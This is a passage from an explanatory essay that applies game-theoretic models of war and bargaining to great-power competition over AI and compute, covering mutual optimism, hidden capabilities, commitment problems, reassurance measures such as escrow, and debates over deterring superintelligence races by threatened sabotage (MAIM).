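The two sides' estimates in 1904 added up to more than 100 percent, a situation known as *mutual optimism*. A little mutual optimism still leaves room for a deal. If the estimates add up to 115 percent and each side's costs are 0.1, the bargaining range is 0.05 wide. The range disappears once the estimates add up to more than 120 percent.

In the two-type example, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can easily add up to more than 100 percent. If A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is weak, it puts its own chance of winning a war at 64 percent. A strong B knows that its own chance is 60 percent. The total is 124 percent, even though both sides have reasoned correctly from the information they have.

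Some political scientists doubt that rational states would fight in such a case. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that if each side sees that the other is willing to fight, each should conclude that it has overestimated its own strength or underestimated its opponent's, and both should then settle. In the example, A does learn from B's refusal of the tough demand that B is strong, and A would like to take the demand back.

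Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that beliefs lead to war through gambles like A's and through costly signals, which Fey and Ramsay leave out. Their reply holds in the single-offer game because A learns the truth only after making its demand. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, still maintain that both sides can be optimistic without going to war, and that war can occur without optimism. That is a fair warning against treating optimism as a complete explanation, but optimism can still make war more likely.

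A refusal is also often ambiguous. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, argues that mutual optimism can cause war because a state finds it hard to work out why its enemy is willing to fight. In his two-round model, each state may have high or low capabilities and high or low resolve. State A, the stronger one, makes an aggressive first offer whatever its own capabilities and resolve, and state B accepts only if it is low on both. A therefore can't tell from a refusal whether B has high capabilities, high resolve or both, and B learns nothing about A's capabilities from the offer. If both have high capabilities, each goes into the war thinking it probably has an edge.

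The two states can also have different ideas of how they will win. A hopes that B will collapse in the first round of fighting, so that A never has to concede anything. B hopes to survive that round and find that A lacks the resolve to continue, in which case A's second offer will be generous.

Debs applies this argument to the Pacific War. In 1940 the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's. Japanese officials preparing for a conference in September 1941 thought an American surrender almost impossible, but hoped that early victories might turn American public opinion against the war. The argument fits the Japanese side well, but Debs's evidence for American hopes of crushing Japan comes from speeches in 1943 and 1944, so it explains the war's continuation better than its start.

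### Why these wars drag on

If a war begins because A misjudged B, A could make a better offer the next day. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, ask why this doesn't end most wars quickly. In their model, one side makes repeated offers while the two fight, and each period of fighting can end in victory for either side or in stalemate. They find that the reason depends on what information the other side is hiding.

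If B is hiding only its costs of fighting, the war is short. B knows that A will soon improve its offer, so it has little reason to accept a bad one. A might as well make the better offer immediately. In one example, the war lasts at most three months if A makes an offer each month, and at most three days if A makes one each day.

Hidden capability can make wars last much longer. Fearon and Jin take the same example and add a tiny difference in strength, so that a strong B would win 51 percent of wars fought to the finish and a weak B 49 percent. The longest possible war then grows from three months to nine with monthly offers, and from three days to more than six months with daily offers.

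An enemy who accepts an offer too readily may be weak enough to beat, just as a seller who accepts a price too readily may be selling a bad car. In the two-type example, suppose that A lowers its demand from 0.8 to 0.55. A strong B still refuses, but a weak B accepts, and A gets less than the 0.6 it would have got by fighting. A therefore improves its offers slowly once its demand falls below 0.6, and a weak B rarely accepts them because it is holding out for the terms a strong state would get.

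War can last even longer if A can break a deal. Accepting a poor offer would reveal that B is weak, and A could then demand more. So B refuses even if it is weak, and A makes offers that nobody expects B to accept. Fearon and Jin call this "fighting rather than bargaining". This phase ends when B has survived long enough for A to conclude that B is probably strong. In many real wars, governments likewise hold to extreme demands for months or years and then suddenly start negotiating seriously. Fearon and Jin say that their model is too simple to fit to data, so its durations show only that long wars are possible under this logic.

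Fighting matters here because it reveals strength. Even when A has to honour any offer that B accepts, and makes offers in very quick succession, the longest possible war is at least twice as long if A learns nothing about B from battles. Two armies learn much about each other by fighting, but states that sabotage each other's data centres might not, especially if neither can tell how much damage it has done.

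### What a rival can see

A rival's compute is much easier to estimate than what the rival can do with it. Analysts can roughly estimate the compute from satellite images, but the images can't show which algorithms a developer uses, how good its unreleased models are, or whether a site is training a new model or serving customers.

Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this gap undermines the sabotage threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and gives four reasons. First, compute, chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs or use of data may matter as much. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Fourth, the spying needed to track progress could itself cause a crisis, partly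 because a state could use what it learned to speed up its own programme.

Arnold's main evidence for the first point is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers used much less money and hardware than comparable American models required, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The case shows that estimates based on hardware can be badly wrong about a rival's models. It doesn't show that a state could reach superintelligence unnoticed, which would be a much larger surprise.

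A government can overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a rush to superintelligence. The United States might also miss a powerful new model design and act too late. The first mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless project, and the second to a rival's dominance. A government that considers the second far worse will be inclined to attack on weak evidence.

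States may also mislead each other on purpose. Arnold expects a state close to superintelligence to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. In the two-type example, B wanted to look strong to get better terms. A state bargaining over compute may want to look strong enough to deserve concessions but not so advanced that it invites an attack, so its rival can't assume that every claim is an exaggeration.

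Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. (Hendrycks is one of the three people who proposed MAIM.) They reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. They also think states will have more time to react than critics fear, since most projections put the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years. They propose improving visibility through talks, inspections and verification of chip locations. They argue that states would need a strong motive to accept such measures, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one.

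MAIM did not create the problem of poor visibility into rivals' AI projects. But it depends on states noticing dangerous projects in time, so poor visibility hurts it more than it would hurt a policy that didn't rely on well-timed attacks. Inspections might help, but a state would have to show inspectors the projects it has most reason to hide.

Arnold thinks that China can assess American AI capabilities more easily than the United States can assess China's, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese firms publish their models. If so, Washington is more likely than Beijing to misjudge how tough a demand it can safely make.

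### Will AI shift the balance of power at all?

Two governments can know whose AI is better and still not know how much military advantage the lead gives. It might decide a war, or it might matter little compared with missiles and submarines. This uncertainty has different effects from uncertainty about who is ahead, because it may be that neither side knows the answer.

Two states can still reach a deal when neither knows their relative power. Suppose that A's chance of winning a war is either 0.7 or 0.4, depending on whether AI turns out to be decisive, and that both sides think these equally likely. Both then put A's chance at 0.55, and both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 to war. The range is as wide as it would be if they knew the truth, and A doesn't have to gamble on whether its rival is a weak or strong type, because the rival has no private knowledge of its strength.

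*How does uncertainty over a critical asset with the potential to change...* (Feng, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, compares shared and private uncertainty in a model of China, Taiwan and the United States. China may use force over Taiwan's chip industry, and the United States may intervene if it thinks AI will change the balance of power. In one version of the model, none of the three knows how much AI will matter, while in the other only Taiwan does.

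When nobody knows the relative power of the two sides, a war involving China, Taiwan and the United States becomes more likely as AI's prospects improve. But if AI looks important enough, China tends to avoid any action that risks war. The uncertainty may also lead the United States to tell Taiwan privately and truthfully whether it would help, even though it would be tempted to leave the fighting to Taiwan.

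When only Taiwan knows how much AI will matter, it instead rejects low offers from China and stops sending cooperative signals to Washington, because it hopes to draw the United States into the war. War becomes more likely, and it may spread if the others already believe that AI matters a great deal. But Taiwan probably wouldn't know more about AI's future than the two countries that lead its development, even though its companies know a lot about chip production and orders.

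Shared ignorance is also safe only if both governments draw the same conclusions from the same facts. Fearon treats disagreement of this kind as a limit on rationality rather than a rational cause of war, but he thinks it quite plausible that military analysts would disagree about new technology. Suppose A's analysts think AI has raised A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, while B's analysts think it is still 0.4. If war costs each side 0.1, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will offer no more than 0.5, so there is no deal that both would accept.

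### When more information raises the risk

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that states are not always safer when they know more about each other, although the discussion above suggests otherwise. Its model covers accidents during a race and leaves out bargaining and attacks.

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has some level of research capability and decides how much of its effort to spend on safety, which slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, and if it has skimped on safety there may be a disaster that hurts both states equally. The authors compare three settings:

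- **No information:** neither state knows even its own capability.
- **Private information:** each state knows its own capability but not its rival's.
- **Public information:** each state knows both.

The risk of disaster is never higher when states have no information about their relative power than when they have private information. A state that doesn't know its relative power can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, so it is reluctant to try.

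Public information can be safer or more dangerous than private information, depending on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If the two states find that they are far apart, they compete less and the leader can be careful. If they find that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first in a highly decisive race. In the main simulation, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once decisiveness passes 6 on the model's scale. At that level, a state that is ahead by 0.1 in performance wins about 65 percent of the time.

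A close race can be very dangerous in the extreme case where the slightest lead guarantees victory. The leader's level of safety then equals its lead in capability divided by a measure of how much it would hate to lose, up to a maximum of 1. If that measure is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.09 gives a 90 percent chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check this, believed it was far behind, and rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would probably have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 gave the United States accurate public evidence of a narrow Soviet lead in space, and it sped up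 in response. These examples only illustrate the theory, because there is just one historical case for each combination of gap size and information.

The model and Fearon's argument are compatible because they concern different dangers. If Washington and Beijing knew exactly how good each other's AI was, they would be less likely to make demands that lead to war. But if they also learned that they were evenly matched, they might take more risks with the technology itself. The authors suggest that openness is safer than secrecy early in a race, when progress depends heavily on luck, but more dangerous near the end. In 2023 they placed AI in the early stage, citing experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected, so the warning about openness late in a race deserves more weight than the authors gave it.

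## Can a state accept a deal with a rival that will soon be much stronger?

Two states can fail to reach a deal even when neither has any secrets. Suppose China knew exactly how strong the United States was today and would be in two years. If American power was about to grow enormously, Washington could offer generous terms now and break them later, and no court could stop it. Powell argues that this commitment problem accounts for some wars that private information explains poorly.

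He uses the Second World War as an example. As British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims during 1939, they grew surer that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. Uncertainty about those aims therefore can't be the only reason Britain fought, because if it were, learning more should have made a settlement easier. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Better intelligence about a rival's AI could likewise convince a government that no deal is worth having.

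### A bargain in two rounds

Suppose that A and B bargain twice, today and tomorrow. The stakes are worth 1 today and 3 tomorrow, because AI will be able to do more by then. A is becoming stronger. If B goes to war today, it has an even chance of winning the stakes in both rounds, and the war costs it 0.2. Its war payoff is

0.5 × (1 + 3) − 0.2 = 1.8

If A will be so strong tomorrow that B can expect nothing then, the most A can hand over today is all of today's prize. That is worth only 1, so B fights. A would be willing to promise B a third of tomorrow's prize as well, which would give each of them 2, more than either would get by fighting. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep that promise tomorrow.

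A smaller shift leaves room for a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning rises only to 0.6, and each side would lose a tenth of the stakes, or 0.3, in a war tomorrow. B could get 0.9 by fighting tomorrow (0.4 × 3 − 0.3), so A will have to concede at least that much. If B also gets the whole of today's prize, peace is worth 1.9 to it, slightly more than war. Peace is worth even more to B if it makes tomorrow's offer, because it then keeps what the two states save by not fighting.

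| A's chance of winning tomorrow | Most that peace is worth to B if A makes tomorrow's offer | If B makes tomorrow's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.6 |

War today is worth 1.8 to B in every row. At 90 percent, no deal is possible. At 70 or 80 percent, a deal depends on B being able to bargain hard tomorrow, which is difficult for the weaker side.

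The growth of the stakes matters as much as the shift in power. If tomorrow's prize were worth 1 instead of 3, war today would be worth only 0.8 to B, so B would accept the whole of today's prize even if it got nothing later. The timing of the shift matters too. If there were three rounds worth 1 each before the shift, A could offer B all 3, which is more than the 2.8 B would expect from war. So a government that expects AI to become far more valuable within a year or two has more reason to fight than one that expects the same change over decades.

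Powell gives a general condition for war, which is that the shift in power from one round to the next exceeds the *bargaining surplus*. This is the gain from peace over all the rounds still to come. Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of all future benefits and A's chance of winning rises once, by an amount Δ. If B cares about the future almost as much as the present, it is sure to fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

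If war destroys 20 percent of all future benefits, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys 40 percent, the shift has to exceed 67 points. Fragile data centres may do little to keep the peace, because *d* covers all future benefits and not just this year's chips. States can rebuild, so a campaign that wrecked most of today's compute might still destroy only a small part of what AI will be worth over several decades. If war destroys only 5 percent, a shift of little more than 5 points leads to war.

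An advantage in striking first creates the same problem. A state that keeps negotiating weakens its position by giving its rival the chance to attack first. If war destroys 20 percent of what the two states are dividing, no division is acceptable to both once striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

Powell also describes how a state may attack even when power is not shifting, because deterring its rival for ever would cost more than fighting it once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Compute is less likely to create this pressure because data centres, unlike missiles, earn money for the companies that build them.

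### When the thing traded is a source of power

The discussion so far has assumed that A grows stronger whatever the two states agree. But an agreement over compute can itself shift the balance of power. If Washington licenses a million chips for China, Beijing will make its next demand from a stronger position. States have had the same difficulty with strategic territory, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967.

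*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) shows that it often makes sense for a state to make the first concession. In its model, state A proposes a new division in every round, and state B accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning depends on the share it held in the previous round, so B can still fight before A has put its latest gain to military use.

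If small gains bring only small increases in strength, A and B never fight, because A can always make a demand small enough that B would rather concede and keep the rest for another round. When A is the side that is gaining, it takes B's holdings a little at a time, which is known as "salami tactics".

How much B ends up conceding depends on how much strength each concession adds to A. In Fearon's model, a division of the compute is stable when A's share equals its chance of winning a war plus what B would lose by fighting. If A holds 60 percent of the compute and war would lose B the equivalent of 5 percent in every round, the division is stable if A's chance of winning is 55 percent.

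- **Compute adds little strength.** Each extra percentage point of compute raises A's chance by half a point, and 60 percent of the compute gives it a 55 percent chance. The division is stable. If A somehow reached 70 percent, its chance would be only 60 percent, and it would have to give some compute back.
- **Compute adds a lot of strength.** Each extra point raises A's chance by two points, and 60 percent of the compute gives it a 70 percent chance. A can demand more, and every gain supports a larger demand, until B has little or nothing left.

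Fearon calls these cases *defence dominance* and *offence dominance*. Well-protected nuclear weapons push AI towards defence dominance, because a country that has them can lose a great deal of compute and still be hard to conquer. AI that speeds up AI research pushes towards offence dominance, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. Under offence dominance, B would lose almost everything even if there were no war.

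Sudden jumps in power are more likely to cause war than gradual ones. Fearon's example is a mountain range between two countries. B may be willing to give up the plain in front of the mountains but not the pass, because A would be much stronger once it held the far side. For compute, the equivalent of the pass would be the amount needed to train a superintelligent system. If two million chips were too few and 2.1 million were enough, B might tolerate A's growth up to two million and then fight over the last 100,000.

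The size of the jump in power that leads to war depends on who makes the offers. Powell finds that if the dissatisfied state makes them and both sides care a great deal about the future, even a small jump can lead to war. If its opponent makes them, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of future benefits that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

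A deal can also fail because the concessions are large and indivisible. Fearon notes that a patient state may then prefer war to handing over even the smallest piece on offer. This is one argument for transferring chips in small batches instead of approving a giant data centre all at once.

Because A's power depends on its compute, A can also offer to grow more slowly. In the two-round example, a cap that held A's chance of winning tomorrow to 60 percent would make a deal possible where none existed before. A would not become dominant, so it would not have to promise to be generous later. B would still need a way to check that A was keeping to the cap.

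### The case that AI makes preventive war likely

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this reasoning to a race for superintelligence. They take their starting assumptions from people who want the United States to race, without claiming that the assumptions are true. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should also expect the race to be very dangerous. Their argument about preventive war has five steps.

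1. **The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.** This requires a very fast jump in capability, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. It also requires a way to defeat their nuclear deterrents.
2. **Rival governments understand this and put survival first.** IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments on both sides, begins with a similar premise: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence.
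3. **They can see the project coming.** Its size would give it away.
4. **They cannot rely on promises.** Nobody could punish a state with such an advantage for breaking its word.
5. **A limited attack looks better than waiting.** The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It might hope for a limited response, since both sides would want to avoid a full nuclear war.

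Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese rival to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely for a project so large. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying doesn't remove the problem, because if China can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

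Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. The case for cooperation therefore depends on winning the race being nearly as bad as losing it. They defend this assumption by pointing to war, loss of control over the AI, and the power that a few people would gain at home.

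### Would leaders believe it, and would they attack?

The weakest steps are probably the first, second and fifth. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no experience of it. They also doubt that an attack would eliminate a rival's AI programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop an activity that looks harmless.

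*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American policy institute, sets out the variables that would push states towards or away from such an attack. The newsletter Import AI highlights the paper's point that the danger is greatest if leaders are convinced that powerful AI will change the world. People who advise governments may therefore make a preventive war more likely by explaining the dangers of AI well.

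Leaders' doubts that AI will be decisive also offer less protection than they used to. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a leader can believe this without expecting a rival's next data centre to end his country's independence.

A decisive strategic advantage may not be possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports that forthcoming work by Coates finds the technical conditions so demanding that a state would probably not meet them even if it alone had powerful AI. This agrees with Fearon's later argument about nuclear deterrence. But this finding reduces the risk of war only if the government that feels threatened believes it.

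The speed of a state's rise also complicates the argument for war. A jump fast enough to give one state a decisive advantage may leave its rival too little time to notice and attack. A slower rise gives the rival time to attack, but also time to catch up.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do the same if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. On this evidence, ordinary progress in AI is unlikely to lead one nuclear power to attack another. The danger would be much greater if a government saw what looked like the start of a sudden jump in a rival's AI and thought it had only weeks or months to act.

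### Can the stronger state promise restraint?

If B attacks because it fears what A will do later, A has an interest in reassuring it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not *trample* them, meaning threaten their survival, even if it could.

Patell and Guest adapt models by Fearon and Powell into a three-step game between a rising state, A, and its rival, B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a costly signal of its good intentions. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. Only an aggressive A gains from using it.

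Suppose, for example, that each side loses 10 in a war, B loses 100 if A tramples it, and an aggressive A gains 50 by doing so. Without any signal, B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that A is aggressive.

A might try to prove its restraint by giving up something valuable now. If A is restrained, it would give up as much as 10, the amount it saves by avoiding war. If A is aggressive, it would give up as much as 60, because it also hopes to gain 50 later. An aggressive state would therefore make any concession that a restrained state would, so B learns nothing from the concession. The state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from looking harmless, whereas with threats, a state that really is willing to fight may give up more to show it than a bluffer would.

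A signal therefore has to change what A will want to do later. The paper compares four kinds.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Could it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if A breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage A's reputation if broken | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever A does later | The immediate expense of mobilising troops | No |
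| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | The upkeep of a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but A recovers it by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

The two pledges that could work would not usually reveal whether A is restrained or aggressive. Both types would make the pledge and keep it, because breaking it would leave either type worse off. The pledge distinguishes them only in the unusual case where an aggressive A is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once than make the pledge.

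One reason it is hard to make the penalty for breaking a deal high enough is that a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a state with powerful AI (the *power-shift problem*). American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. If AI also made the country vastly richer, it could afford to lose a deposit that seems huge now.

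The *type-shift problem* is that A may change. A new president may be more aggressive than the last, and the prospect of overwhelming power may tempt a leader who had never wanted it. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive by the time it has the advantage, *c* the cost of war to B, and *V* the loss B suffers if A tramples it. B holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

With the numbers above, the limit is 10 percent, so B may attack a state it believes is sincere if it thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the next government will be worse. This applies when the penalty is too small to restrain that next government. A big enough penalty would restrain any leader, however aggressive, but it would be the hardest to get through Congress.

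### Taking the option away

A stronger approach is for A to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. A could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or mounting devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when their operators order it.

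Nobody can guarantee either today. Developers cannot reliably make AI refuse requests, and someone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo its training. B would need to check the systems it knew about and be confident that A had no secret ones. Even a harmless-looking research system might invent something that A could turn into a weapon. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so each system would have to pass the restriction on to its successor. Locking in AI behaviour that firmly would also be dangerous, because people might need to correct the system later.

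Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures that the United States could begin soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. That requirement would need to be worded to cover AI-enabled strikes, which might involve no troops and last much less than a week. A 2014 war powers bill, which never became law, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

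Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon published new rules for AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close and speed up their own programmes.

The paper's more speculative ideas would bind the United States more tightly. *Active shields* are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, although both sides would have reason to try to fool their sensors. *Automatic degradation* would disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. It resembles the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

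*Escrow* is the idea that fits compute best. The United States could keep a large number of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would lose little in peacetime, and the arrangement could last indefinitely. But unless the host acted quickly, the United States might use its new military power to take the chips back. And the chips would protect the rival only if losing them hurt the United States more than attacking the rival benefited it. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this at present.

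### How much reassurance is enough?

If B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage and that A wants to use it, Patell and Guest think only a major policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might reassure B. Real governments are less certain. B might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A is on course to get it, or that A would use it to override other states' interests.

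The chance that B is trampled is the product of these three probabilities. If B puts each at 50 percent, the chance is 12.5 percent, just above the 10 percent at which it would attack in the example. A then only has to lower B's estimate that A has hostile intent from 50 to 40 percent to bring the chance down to 10 percent.

If an attack had only an even chance of stopping A, attacking would be worthwhile for B only if the danger were at least 20 percent. The threshold would also be 20 percent if B could instead halve its losses from falling behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach for the United States, which would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces whoever leads the race. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*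 (2026) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other's AI projects.

Restraint may also need to last only for a limited time, if B expects to catch up in AI or find some other source of strength. The United States could put assets in escrow and agree not to recover them until some years after it builds powerful AI. B could use those years to negotiate a lasting settlement or build up its own AI.

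## Would the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

Reassurance requires a state to let its rival build superintelligence and hope that it turns out well. A state that can't accept this might threaten to sabotage the project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could keep the peace. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.) In the situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), every state expects its rivals to sabotage an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, so none makes one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own ruin.

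### From spying to open attack

The threatened actions form an *escalation ladder*. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it finds one that it considers dangerous, it can sabotage the project secretly, then mount open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends starting with milder measures because this gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether those measures are enough.

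Besides inspections, Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states make the arrangement more stable by explaining the ladder in advance and discussing which kinds of AI development would provoke sabotage. States would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation. In his essay for IAPS, Oscar Delaney adds that a government that favours MAIM should build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. He argues that it should also stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what it is doing and have less need of missiles.

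The original paper presents MAIM as the situation the leading AI powers are already in. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the same case to a general audience, says only that MAIM "will become the default regime". *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticizes the paper for blurring description and recommendation. A reply beneath their article defended the description, arguing that states can already cripple a rival's large AI projects and would have a motive to do so if the rival got far enough ahead.

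Having the means and motive to sabotage a rival's AI project does not yet amount to deterrence. MAIM's defenders don't name any project that a government has dropped because it feared sabotage, and MIRI asked in a 2025 essay why states had gone no further than export controls. MAIM is better understood as a prediction about what governments will do once they take superintelligence seriously.

### Delaney's three claims

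Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, assuming that the United States leads the race. The percentages are his own estimates, each conditional on the earlier claims being true.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China will therefore attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60 percent).
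3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

His *descriptive* conclusion is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. His *normative* conclusion is that this is the safest likely path, so people should try to bring it about.

Multiplying the three estimates gives the descriptive conclusion a probability of about 25 percent. This isn't exactly the chance that deterrence works, because the second claim is true only if China attacks, and nobody has to carry out a threat that works perfectly.

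The usual objection to the first claim is that China's nuclear weapons would still protect it. But Delaney points out that China would also suffer if the United States lost control of its own AI, and no American promise of restraint can remove that danger. Beijing might not see the threat coming, since influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

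The second claim depends on whether Chinese leaders would rather risk war than wait. They might hope to keep up by copying or stealing American models, although China would get less out of those models with less compute. They might also expect the United States to leave China alone even if the United States could win a confrontation, because winning could still be expensive and would disrupt trade. They would certainly worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

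A state that threatens sabotage can therefore be deterred itself. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protect them, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology. Threats of retaliation are least convincing against small or deniable attacks, so attacks on the lower rungs of the ladder are the hardest to deter. They are probably also the least able to stop a determined rival.

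On the third claim, Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A president could present a slowdown as a safety precaution, and if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably agree to slow its own projects too. But leaders might refuse to look weak. They might also think the threat was a bluff, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence.

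The last two claims affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. If a convincing American promise of retaliation cut both estimates to 30 percent, the total would fall from 25 percent to about 6 percent.

Whether deterrence by sabotage is desirable depends on further judgements. Someone who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some strikes on data centres to get one. Someone who fears nuclear war more, or who puts a low value on a future shared with the Chinese government, might prefer that the United States race to build superintelligence.

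### Denial or punishment?

A threat to sabotage the dangerous project works mainly by denial, while a threat to attack anything else works by punishment. MIRI's essay notes that strategists usually consider denial less likely to escalate. But denial works only if sabotage would make the project very likely to fail.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND see a further weakness in denial. A state that obeys the threat gives up its AI programme, while a state that ignores it may lose the same programme to sabotage. The threat therefore gives a state little reason to obey.

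A simple calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Compared with holding back, let *G* be what a state gains by reaching superintelligence first, *k* what it wastes if sabotage stops it, and *h* any further punishment. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing is a bad bet when

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *k* + *h*)

| Gain from winning (*G*) | Wasted investment (*k*) | Further punishment (*h*) | Chance of success that sabotage needs |
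|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | over 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | over 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | over 50% |

The numbers here and in the later examples are invented. When the prize is large, sabotage deters a race only if it works almost every time or comes with severe punishment. Cautious leaders might give up sooner than the formula implies, because governments often dislike risking a large loss even when the odds are in their favour.

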